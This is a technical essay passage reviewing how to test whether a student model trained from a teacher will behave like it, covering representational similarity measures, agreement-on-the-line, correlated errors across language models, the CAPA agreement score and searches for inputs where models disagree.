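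Measures based on canonical correlation, by contrast, look for combinations of units in one model that correlate with combinations in the other. They largely disregard how strongly each combination varies, which makes them sensitive to noise. Using one such measure, PWCCA, Ding and colleagues found that the seventh layers of two BERT models pretrained with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer within a single model.

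Neighbour overlap uses no distances in its final score. For each input $i$, we find the $k$ other inputs with the closest activations in each model, which gives a list $N^X_i$ for the teacher and $N^Y_i$ for the student, and average the share that the two lists have in common:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\big|N^X_i\cap N^Y_i\big|$$

The score ignores how far away the neighbours are and how the more distant inputs are arranged. With $k = 1$ and only the four requests in the table, the bank's models get a perfect 1, because in both models the nearest neighbour of each small request is the other small one. With hundreds of requests of each kind, the nearest neighbours of a small confirmed request would all be confirmed in the teacher, but about half would be unconfirmed in the student, so the overlap could not be much above 50%. Neighbour overlap can detect the missing distinction, but only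 with enough inputs of each kind.

These measures also leave out how the rest of the network uses the activations. If the student had a confirmation unit identical to the teacher's but its later layers didn't use it, every score for this layer would be perfect, even though the two models would give opposite answers to small unconfirmed transfers.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour on shifted tests

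Ding and colleagues tested how well these measures predict accuracy on off-distribution inputs. One of their experiments used the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT from McCoy and colleagues. They recorded each model's activations on *ordinary* sentence pairs and took the model with the highest accuracy on part of the HANS test as a reference. They then checked whether the models with the least similar activations to the reference also had the least similar accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that the two orders match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

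| Models | Shifted test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of BERT, one pretraining run | HANS pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 smaller BERT models, ten pretraining runs | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 models | Sentence pairs that need reasoning about numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 image classifiers, separate random starts | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

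The first row is the best evidence that activations can help with the finite-prompt problem. Models that differed on the misleading pairs also differed somewhat on ordinary sentences, so the researchers could detect part of the difference without off-distribution inputs.

Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's $\tau$, which makes the size of these correlations easier to interpret. If there are no ties, the model with activations closer to the reference also has the closer accuracy in a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs. On HANS, this is 70% of pairs for Procrustes distance and 66% for CKA. On corrupted photographs, it is 53% and 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

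The correlation was much higher for models that shared a base model, but the experiment doesn't show that sharing it was the reason. Those models also varied far more in HANS accuracy, from 0 to nearly 60%, so the measures had larger differences to detect. Ding and colleagues suggest both explanations. Accuracy is also an imperfect stand-in for agreement.

Another of their experiments shows that CKA can be insensitive to large losses of information. They removed directions from BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with those in which activations varied least. They had to remove 97% of the directions before the change in CKA exceeded the usual difference between two pretraining seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using that layer to classify film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The change in Procrustes distance exceeded the difference between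 seeds when 85% of the directions had been removed and the classifier's accuracy was 70%.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark that compares 24 measures on six tests. No measure did best everywhere. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs, such as links between research papers. Orthogonal Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half.

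One of the six tests comes closer to assessing whether similarity predicts agreement, because it compares similarity scores with differences in the models' individual outputs instead of their overall accuracy. For BERT models classifying film reviews, the correlation was 0.48 for CKA, 0.40 for Procrustes and 0.54 for a form of neighbour overlap. For one type of image classifier, the figures were 0.30, 0.24 and 0.36. However, the models differed only in their seeds, and the inputs came from the ordinary test data.

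Klabunde and colleagues also tested whether the measures could identify which models had learned a shortcut. They added an artificial clue to the training data that gave away the correct label always, sometimes or no more often than chance, then recorded activations on test inputs with random clues. A good measure should rate models trained with equally reliable clues as more similar to each other than to the rest. For the image classifiers, CKA, Procrustes and neighbour overlap all separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. For BERT on film reviews, they scored 0.38, 0.43 and 0.64, and no other measure scored above 0.64. Even the perfect separation on images depended on test inputs in which the clue no longer matched the label. In the bank's case, the same test would require requests in which amount and confirmation no longer go together.

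### From similar outputs to similar activations

One might hope that a student that matches its teacher's outputs closely must also have learned similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this holds for exact matches but can fail for very close ones. They study models whose output probabilities have the form

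$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of final activations for input $x$ and $g(y)$ is a list of numbers for output $y$. Most language models and image classifiers fit this description. Suppose two such models give the same probability to every output on *every possible input*. Then, under a mild technical condition, the final activations of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. But this assumes agreement on all inputs, which is what a developer wants to find out.

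Nielsen and colleagues construct a counterexample for models whose outputs match only approximately. Both models group their inputs into clusters, one for each output, but the second model arranges the clusters in a different order. As the vectors $g(y)$ get longer, both models assign almost all probability to the same answers. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their activations never rises above 0.001.

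The divergence can become this small because it weights each output by its probability, so the ratios among very unlikely outputs barely affect it. Those ratios still reflect how a model arranges its clusters, and they are the ones Hinton and colleagues valued in soft labels. A student can therefore have almost no soft-label loss and still arrange its inputs quite differently from its teacher. Nielsen and colleagues propose a stricter distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that activations must be similar when this distance is small enough. The image classifiers they trained were too far apart for this guarantee to apply.

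Two of those classifiers had nearly the same loss on test photographs (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The canonical correlation between their activations was 0.55. This pair shows that models can perform equally well without having similar representations. Their outputs differed, though, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the evidence that models with nearly equal outputs can have dissimilar representations still comes from the artificial construction.

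The theory is more favourable in the other direction. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two models' activations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ representationally similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input $X$:

$$I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(X; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0$$

This means that once we know either model's activations, the other's add no information about the input. Both therefore contain the same information about any answer that the input determines, which the paper calls functional similarity. Functionally similar models may not meet this stricter condition, because they can discard different irrelevant details. For example, two bank models might both keep the amount and the confirmation, but only one might keep the time of day.

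This supports the reply from similar learning less than it appears to. Equal information leads to equal predictions only if each model has an ideal output layer that extracts everything relevant. The bank's student might hold the confirmation in its activations and never use it. The definition also requires exact equality, which a CKA of 0.994 doesn't establish. And it applies to a chosen distribution of inputs, so if that distribution contains no small unconfirmed transfers, the two models can satisfy the definition and still represent such transfers differently.

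Almudévar and Ortega recommend a more practical test called stitching. Researchers train a small layer to convert one model's activations into a form the other model's remaining layers can use, then measure the combined model's accuracy. The test has to succeed in both directions, because one model's activations may contain all the information in the other's, plus more. Stitching is a more direct test of behaviour than CKA because it uses a real model's later layers, but it still covers only the inputs tested.

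### Whether capable models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They expected this across architectures and training data, and even between text and image models. If they are right, a student with a new architecture might come to represent the world much as its teacher does, without sharing any weights.

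Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured neighbour overlap with $k = 10$. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models.

The overlap was small. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) with one vision model and one language model and got 0.135, so fewer than 1.4 of the ten neighbours matched on average. Chance would give about 0.01. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions instead, the overlap fell to 0.008. Both models may choose the same neighbour in a small collection because nothing closer is available, but in a large one the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Koepke and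 colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that the upward trend levels off for recent language models.

The overlap falls partly because of how it is measured. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, so the same $k$ becomes a stricter test. The overlap stays roughly constant if $k$ grows in proportion to the collection. When the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, the overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90%. For Pythia language models pretrained from different seeds, which have more in common, the paper's fitted trend implies a fall of only about 4%. That result is more encouraging for a teacher and student of the same design, though it comes from just four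 pairs.

Huh and colleagues had also seen an upward trend in CKA, and the argument about this trend turns on chance. CKA isn't zero for unrelated activations. If we match the inputs at random, its average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of independent directions in which their activations vary. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both, chance gives a CKA of about 0.1. With 201 inputs it gives 0.5. Larger models tend to have wider layers, which can raise the chance level. They also have more layers, so researchers who report the best score over all pairs of layers give them more opportunities for a high one.

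Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They matched images with random captions many times, recomputed the best score each time, and set the new zero at the level that only 5% of these shuffled scores exceeded. This calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but the one for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore limit the hypothesis to local neighbourhoods. As models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which inputs are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

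You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the agreement extends beyond local structure. They connected all the inputs by the set of links with the smallest total length, and found that more capable models also shared more of these links. But when Shi and colleagues examined links of this kind, about 88% of the shared ones joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the result adds little independent evidence about larger-scale structure.

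Shi and colleagues also found that the calibration can remove a trend by itself. The best shuffled score usually comes from the layer with the largest effective dimension, which need not be the layer that produced the best real score. If this dimension grows quickly with model size, the calibration takes more away from larger models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with vision models:

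| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They consider global convergence an open question. Their results are also fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, a simpler way of scaling the activations reversed the trend for both CKA (from 0.70 to −1.00) and neighbour overlap (from 0.84 to −0.92). So even the neighbourhood finding, which appears robust, can depend on how the activations are scaled.

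### Language models compared with each other

In most cases of interest, the teacher and student are both language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights.

Chance inflation is unlikely to explain why untrained models were more similar than trained ones, because neighbour overlap gave the same order (0.592 untrained, 0.435 trained) and its chance level was below 1%. Untrained models can't reason about the problems, so their similarity must come from the inputs and from shared features of the architectures. Training made the models less similar. Since untrained models had a CKA above 0.85, a score of 0.85 between teacher and student doesn't by itself show that they learned similar representations.

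CKA didn't track agreement between answers either. Average CKA was 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Some of that gap may be an artefact, since the number of problems in each group varied between pairs and CKA has a higher chance level on smaller sets. But to predict agreement, CKA would have to be clearly higher where the models agreed. In school mathematics, though, CKA was higher on problems that most of the models solved (0.89) than on those that most of them failed (0.76). The other subjects combined showed the reverse pattern. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics problems allow few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones.

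CKA depended most on which layers were compared. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. High scores in the earlier layers therefore seem to reflect similar processing of the input, while the computation closer to the answer is much less alike. Shared information may also have little influence on behaviour. When Usama and Chang removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed, depending on the test.

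### What a score can add to a forecast

No CKA or Procrustes value corresponds to a fixed agreement rate, so a developer who wanted to forecast agreement from similarity would need to measure both in many comparable pairs of models. The closest example is Ding and colleagues' experiment with copies of one pretrained BERT, where similarity on ordinary sentences was a moderately useful predictor of accuracy on misleading ones. That could help a developer who has trained several students from one base model decide which to examine first. The same measures were much weaker predictors among models with separate pretraining or random starts, and none of these experiments tested whether a student of a new design would agree with its teacher on unfamiliar inputs.

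Similarity scores are easier to interpret alongside suitable controls. Shuffled inputs show how much similarity arises by chance, untrained networks show how much comes from architecture, and a student of an unrelated teacher shows how much comes from learning the same task. Small gains over these controls may still mean little for behaviour. In Stanton and colleagues' experiment, starting the student from the teacher's random initial weights slightly raised the similarity of their early layers but did not raise the agreement between their predictions.

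A low score in the later layers is a reason to look for differences, but it doesn't prove there are any, because different activations can support the same answers. A high score is limited evidence of agreement, since it also comes from a finite set of inputs. In the bank's training data, amount and confirmation always vary together, so a unit that tracks one looks the same as a unit that tracks the other. Activations could reveal the difference only if the developer included requests in which amount and confirmation don't vary together, and the models' answers would already disagree on those requests.

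## Agreement rates between separately trained models

Similar activations are at best indirect evidence of similar behaviour, so many researchers have compared models' answers directly. In most of this work, neither model learned from the other. If two such models agree more often than their accuracy alone explains, the extra agreement must come from something else they share, such as their design, their training data or the test questions.

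### Agreement before and after a shift

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested hundreds of image classifiers on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, such as the same images with artificial snow. They plotted each pair of models as a point, with its agreement rate on ordinary images on one axis and its agreement rate on shifted images on the other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line:

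$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ordinary}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the differences between rates close to 100%. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the shift but not on the pair.

For artificial snow, $a$ is 0.766 and $b$ is −0.266. If two models agree on 95% of ordinary images, $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.645, and 0.766 × 1.645 − 0.266 is about 0.99, which corresponds to 84% agreement on the snowy images. The table applies the fitted lines to four shifts:

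| Shift | If the pair agrees on 80% of ordinary images | If the pair agrees on 95% of ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 70% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, artificial snow | 65% | 84% |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 71% | 91% |
| Satellite images from other times and places | 75% | 93% |

The drop in agreement between models follows a regular pattern. For example, a pair that disagrees on 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images disagrees on about 16% of snowy ones.

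Pairs of models with different architectures fall on the same line as pairs that share an architecture, and so do two saved versions of a network from a single training run. Architecture may affect how often two models agree on ordinary images, but once we know that rate, knowing their architectures seems to add little to predicting their average agreement after one of these shifts.

The accuracy of single models follows a line with almost the same $a$ and $b$. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can fit the line to unlabelled images and use it to estimate how accurate a model will be after the shift. On most of the shifts where the line held, the estimates were within about two percentage points of the true accuracy.

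The line fit much less well for two other shifts. It explained only 23% of the variation in agreement between pairs for images of cancer tissue from different hospitals and 42% for photographs from wildlife cameras, compared with at least 97% for the shifts in the table. Accuracy did not follow a clear line for the tissue or wildlife images either.

Even where a line relates models' agreement on ordinary images to their agreement on shifted ones, it applies to only one kind of shift. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifiers agreed on only 49% of ObjectNet images, whereas the line for newly collected ImageNet photographs would predict about 65%, given how often the classifiers agreed on ordinary images.

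### Why a predictable average is not enough

A line can appear even if the models have little in common. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a simple example for accuracy, though it warns against treating the example as the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each network has a single skill level $s$. If a network classifies an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, its accuracy is

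$$\text{Acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

A shift changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but not $s$. $\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc})$ is a linear function of $s$ both before and after the shift, so plotting one value against the other puts all the networks on the same line. This only requires that the networks tend to misclassify the same images.

Weaker ImageNet models rarely get an image right that a stronger one gets wrong. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared 66 models and found that this happened on less than 9% of images for every pair, and on less than 5% for 76% of pairs. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent errors, it would happen on 14% of images. Mania and Sra also prove that models' accuracies before and after a distribution shift must lie close to a line if the stronger model gets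 everything right that the weaker one does and the shift is not too large.

The agreement line doesn't follow from this, because agreement also depends on which wrong answers the models give. Baek and colleagues left it unexplained. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that none of this earlier work gives conditions under which separately trained models will agree.

Suppose the snowy test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes, and two pairs of models each agree on 84% of them. The first pair's 1,600 disagreements might be spread across all the classes, while the second pair's might include all 1,000 ship images. Both pairs would appear at the same point on the plot, even though one model's answer for a ship would not reliably predict the other's in the second pair.

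A developer also needs a sample of the shifted inputs to fit the line. Running both models on that sample already shows where they disagree, so the line adds nothing to a check for disagreement and can't help with inputs that nobody has collected.

### Shared randomness and shared base models

How much two models agree on shifted inputs depends on what they share. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) study two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting weights. They calculate the average squared difference between two networks' outputs when the networks share their training examples, their first-layer weights or neither. Sharing either one reduces the difference on both ordinary and shifted inputs. But whether disagreement on shifted inputs is linearly related to disagreement on ordinary inputs depends on what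 the networks share and how large they are relative to the data. In this simplified setting, the line for disagreement can also have a different intercept from the line for error, even when the slopes match.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model and varied one source of randomness at a time: the order of the data, which tenth of the data each copy trained on, or the random starting weights of a new final layer. When the copies differed only in the order or choice of data, their agreement fell much less under distribution shift than their accuracy did. They increasingly made the same mistakes, as one would expect if they still relied on tendencies from pretraining.

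A new random final layer was enough to remove most of this extra agreement. In one experiment, the weights of CLIP, a pretrained image model, were frozen, so all the copies computed identical activations and differed only in a single linear layer. They still disagreed enough on shifted images to follow the accuracy line. The 100 copies of BERT that differed on subject-object swaps had also started with different random final layers.

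The source of randomness mattered less when the researchers fine-tuned whole language models than it did for CLIP's final layer. They also fine-tuned language models from several developers, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and tested them on questions about product reviews, Reddit posts and other text unlike their training passages. Pairs with different base models all fell on one line, which again matched the line for accuracy. In image models, by contrast, different kinds of pretraining can produce different accuracy lines. The paper suggests that the language models' pretraining texts were more alike. Without fine-tuning on the task, agreement did not reliably predict accuracy.

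### When language models are wrong together

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of similarity, so work on language models has concentrated on mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took every question that both models of a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. They used the published answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. They then estimated how several factors affect this rate:

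| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

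The chance levels differ because most Hugging Face questions had ten options and Helm's had four. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed more often than chance. On Helm, accuracy affected agreement much more than having the same developer did, and accuracy still had an effect when the models came from different companies.

The architecture figure may overstate the effect of architecture alone, because some pairs with the same architecture may also share a base model. On Helm, a Llama model and a version of it that can also process images gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two are directly related. Public information may therefore not be enough to establish that two models are independent.

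### CAPA, a score adjusted for accuracy

Goel and colleagues use a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which covers all the questions and takes account of the models' confidence. It begins with the probability that two models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o|x)\,p_2(o|x)$$

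The inner sum runs over the options $o$ for question $x$, and $n$ is the number of questions. The comparison is with two independent models that have the same average probabilities of a correct answer, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has $m$ options, they would agree at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

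CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 for independent models, 1 for models that agree completely, and negative for models that agree less often than independent ones would.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions, always with full confidence. Both are right on 72. Both are wrong on 12, with the same wrong answer on 8 of them. On each of the other 16, exactly one is right, and these split evenly, so each model scores 80%. They agree on 72 + 8 = 80 questions, which makes $c_{\text{obs}}$ 0.80. Independence would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.653, so

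$$\kappa_p = \frac{0.80 - 0.653}{1 - 0.653} \approx 0.42$$

The same pair scores 8 out of 12, or 67%, on Kim and colleagues' measure. Two models that were each 90% accurate would have a CAPA of about −0.07 at the same 80% agreement rate.

CAPA doesn't adjust for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly. On the other half, each is right 60% of the time, independently, and chooses among the wrong options at random. Both models score 80% overall. They agree on every easy question and about 41% of the hard ones, an average of 71%, so their CAPA is 0.15 even though they have nothing in common except which questions they find hard.

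Goel and colleagues found that CAPA, their measure of similarity between models, rises as models become more capable. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them by this measure, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who uses a model closely related to the student as a judge may therefore overrate the student.

### Families and frontier models

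*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models from eight families, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, on questions about images. The correlation between two models' scores across questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. This measures whether two models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Models in a family share architecture, training data and training methods, and some of the Qwen models are fine-tuned versions of one base model, so the gap of 0.14 can't be attributed to any one of these factors. The correlation between families is also large, and Bugaud estimates that the 17 models together carried about as much independent information as three.

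*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of small language models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those of models from different families. The models estimated unknown quantities, with no answer options to choose from. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models.

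Similar capability may matter more than shared family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. On RewardBench, a standard test of such judgements, the errors of frontier models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as for two Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A new model that is much more capable than its predecessor could therefore share few of its mistakes, though the paper doesn't identify the cause of these differences in correlation.

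*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model (90.5%). But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models still differed a good deal.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether ordinary writing can predict which models will fail together. They calculated a distance for each of the 703 pairs among 38 models, based on how well a compression program could use one model's answers to shorten the other's after adjusting for character frequency. Pairs that were further apart gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, with an average rank correlation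 of −0.22 after controlling for capability and for similarity of meaning. Ordinary outputs therefore contain some information about shared failures elsewhere, but too little to predict them for a particular pair.

### Where shared errors come from

Shared mistakes would support the reply that appeals to similar learning if they came from a common inductive bias. They could also come from overlapping training data, in which case they would support that reply only for successors trained on similar text. Some shared mistakes may also come from the test itself.

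Errors in the answer key alone can produce the pattern that Kim and colleagues found for accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of four-option questions, and two models make independent errors and choose among the wrong options at random. If each model gives the true answer to 60% of the questions, they will agree on 37% of the questions where the key marks both wrong, barely above the 33% expected by chance. If each gives the true answer to 90%, the rate rises to 78%, because most of the shared answers that the key marks wrong are actually correct.

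In the study of estimation questions, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible errors in the answer key. Removing them changed the average error by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main source of error there. This finding may not hold for multiple-choice leaderboards, where one wrong answer in the key can account for a large part of an accurate model's few errors.

Measuring two models' errors against the same answers can also make the errors correlate, even when the answers are correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But if an error is the forecast minus what happened, two forecasters who always forecast 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome alone determines both. Part of the 0.77 may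 therefore reflect surprising outcomes.

Agreement between models may also come from how they respond to the answer format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a bias toward certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The pattern that remained after further controls was marginal, and two pairs of near-duplicate models accounted for part of it.

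*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT and Claude models on very difficult science questions, against a baseline that preserved each model's habit of favoring certain answer letters. For the two smaller Claude models, the shared wrong answers exceeded this baseline, so letter habits don't fully explain them. The excess could reflect a common bias, a misconception in the training text or a flawed question, and the test can't distinguish these.

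Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou allowed for this by using all the other models to estimate how likely two wrong answers to a question are to match. The pairs still failed together more often than expected. But the baseline treats whether one model gets a question wrong as independent of whether the other does, so hard questions alone would produce an excess. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure mixes failing on the same questions with choosing the same wrong answer.

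Separately trained models may agree on an answer marked wrong because the option is tempting or because the answer key is mistaken. A tempting option is less of a problem for the claim that the models generalize similarly. If nearly every capable model chooses it, they do generalize similarly, and a student would probably choose it as its teacher did. If the key is mistaken, their agreement shows only that they all know the correct answer.

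Researchers have to vary architecture or data while holding the other fixed to separate their effects, and the clearest examples come from image classifiers. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, a forerunner of CAPA based only on whether two models are right or wrong on the same images. It found that quite different convolutional networks were more consistent with each other than human observers were. All the networks had trained on ImageNet, so either their designs or their data could explain this consistency.

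*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet with altered image styles. On five sets of shifted images, these two networks shared fewer errors than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on ImageNet, though the difference was small for silhouettes. In this comparison, shared training data mattered more than shared architecture. The paper's explanation is that any sufficiently flexible network will find the same shortcuts in the same data. A vision transformer, another flexible design, shared more errors with ResNet-50 than with BagNet-9, a much more constrained network.

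The training objective also affects how closely models agree. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. Ordinary classifiers made similar errors to each other, while image generators adapted to classify images made different errors, closer to those people make. A student with a new design could therefore differ from its teacher because its training objective changed, even if both saw the same images.

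For language models, no study in this group varies data and architecture separately. An experiment could do this by pretraining four models, one for each combination of two architectures and two bodies of text, and comparing them on questions with carefully checked answers. If models trained on the same text agreed more than models with the same architecture, data would matter more. Chang and colleagues did part of this for one architecture when they compared refusals. Changing the training data lowered the correlation between separately pretrained models only slightly. The remaining similarity may still come from the models' shared design or from the shared prompts, some of which were presumably more obviously harmful than others.

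### Questions without a correct answer

Most of these measurements use questions with a correct answer. Capable models often agree on such questions because they answer correctly, and their remaining errors are mostly failures of knowledge or reasoning. But two models can fully understand a choice between a business goal and a small risk of injury and still choose differently. Similarly, a shared misconception about Colombian law does not suggest that two models would make the same choice if they could act unobserved.

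Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants suited particular jobs, a task that calls for more judgement. The models' errors, measured as differences from a human rating, correlated at about 0.65 on average. As with the forecasts, some of this correlation comes from comparing the models with the same human rating, because an unusually harsh or generous rating affects every model's error at once.

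Direct agreement avoids that problem, and the study of judges provides enough information to work it out. If two judges choose between two responses, each with accuracy $p$ and with errors that correlate at $\rho$, they agree on a share

$$1 - 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

of the pairs. On RewardBench, the six frontier judges averaged 89% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.44, which implies that two typical judges agree on 89% of the pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the choices concern safety, their errors correlated almost as strongly (0.41), but they matched the human preference only 68% of the time. Two such judges would agree on about 74% of the pairs, more than the 56% expected from independent errors. They would still reach opposite verdicts on roughly one pair in four.

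## Searching for inputs on which teacher and student disagree

Random testing seldom turns up rare disagreements, but a developer can search for them directly. Write $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ for the teacher's and student's outputs on an input $x$. The task is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} d\big(T(x), S(x)\big)$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs that the developer considers plausible. Most research of this kind compares separately trained image classifiers, but the same search works for a teacher and its student.

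If the search finds the 40-dollar unconfirmed transfer, the developer knows that the bank's student has the wrong rule. If it finds nothing, the two models may agree throughout $\mathcal{X}$, or the search may have missed inputs on which they disagree. The choice of $\mathcal{X}$ also matters, because a narrow set repeats the ordinary test and a very wide one contains mostly inputs that nobody would ever send.

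### Selecting from a large pool

The simplest method is to run both models on many unlabelled inputs and look at those on which they differ most. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, call this a maximum discrepancy competition. They ran 11 ImageNet classifiers on 168,000 photographs from Flickr. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they took the photographs on which both were at least 80% confident and ranked them by how much the two answers differed in meaning. By this measure, mistaking a church for a fountain counted for much more than confusing two water birds. They then selected the top 30 photographs for each pair.

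That left the 1,650 photographs with the strongest disagreements for people to check, a number that does not grow with the size of the pool. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of them, and neither was right on 13.6%. The disagreement was harmless on the other 32.9%, where both were right, usually because the photograph showed two objects and each classifier named a different one.

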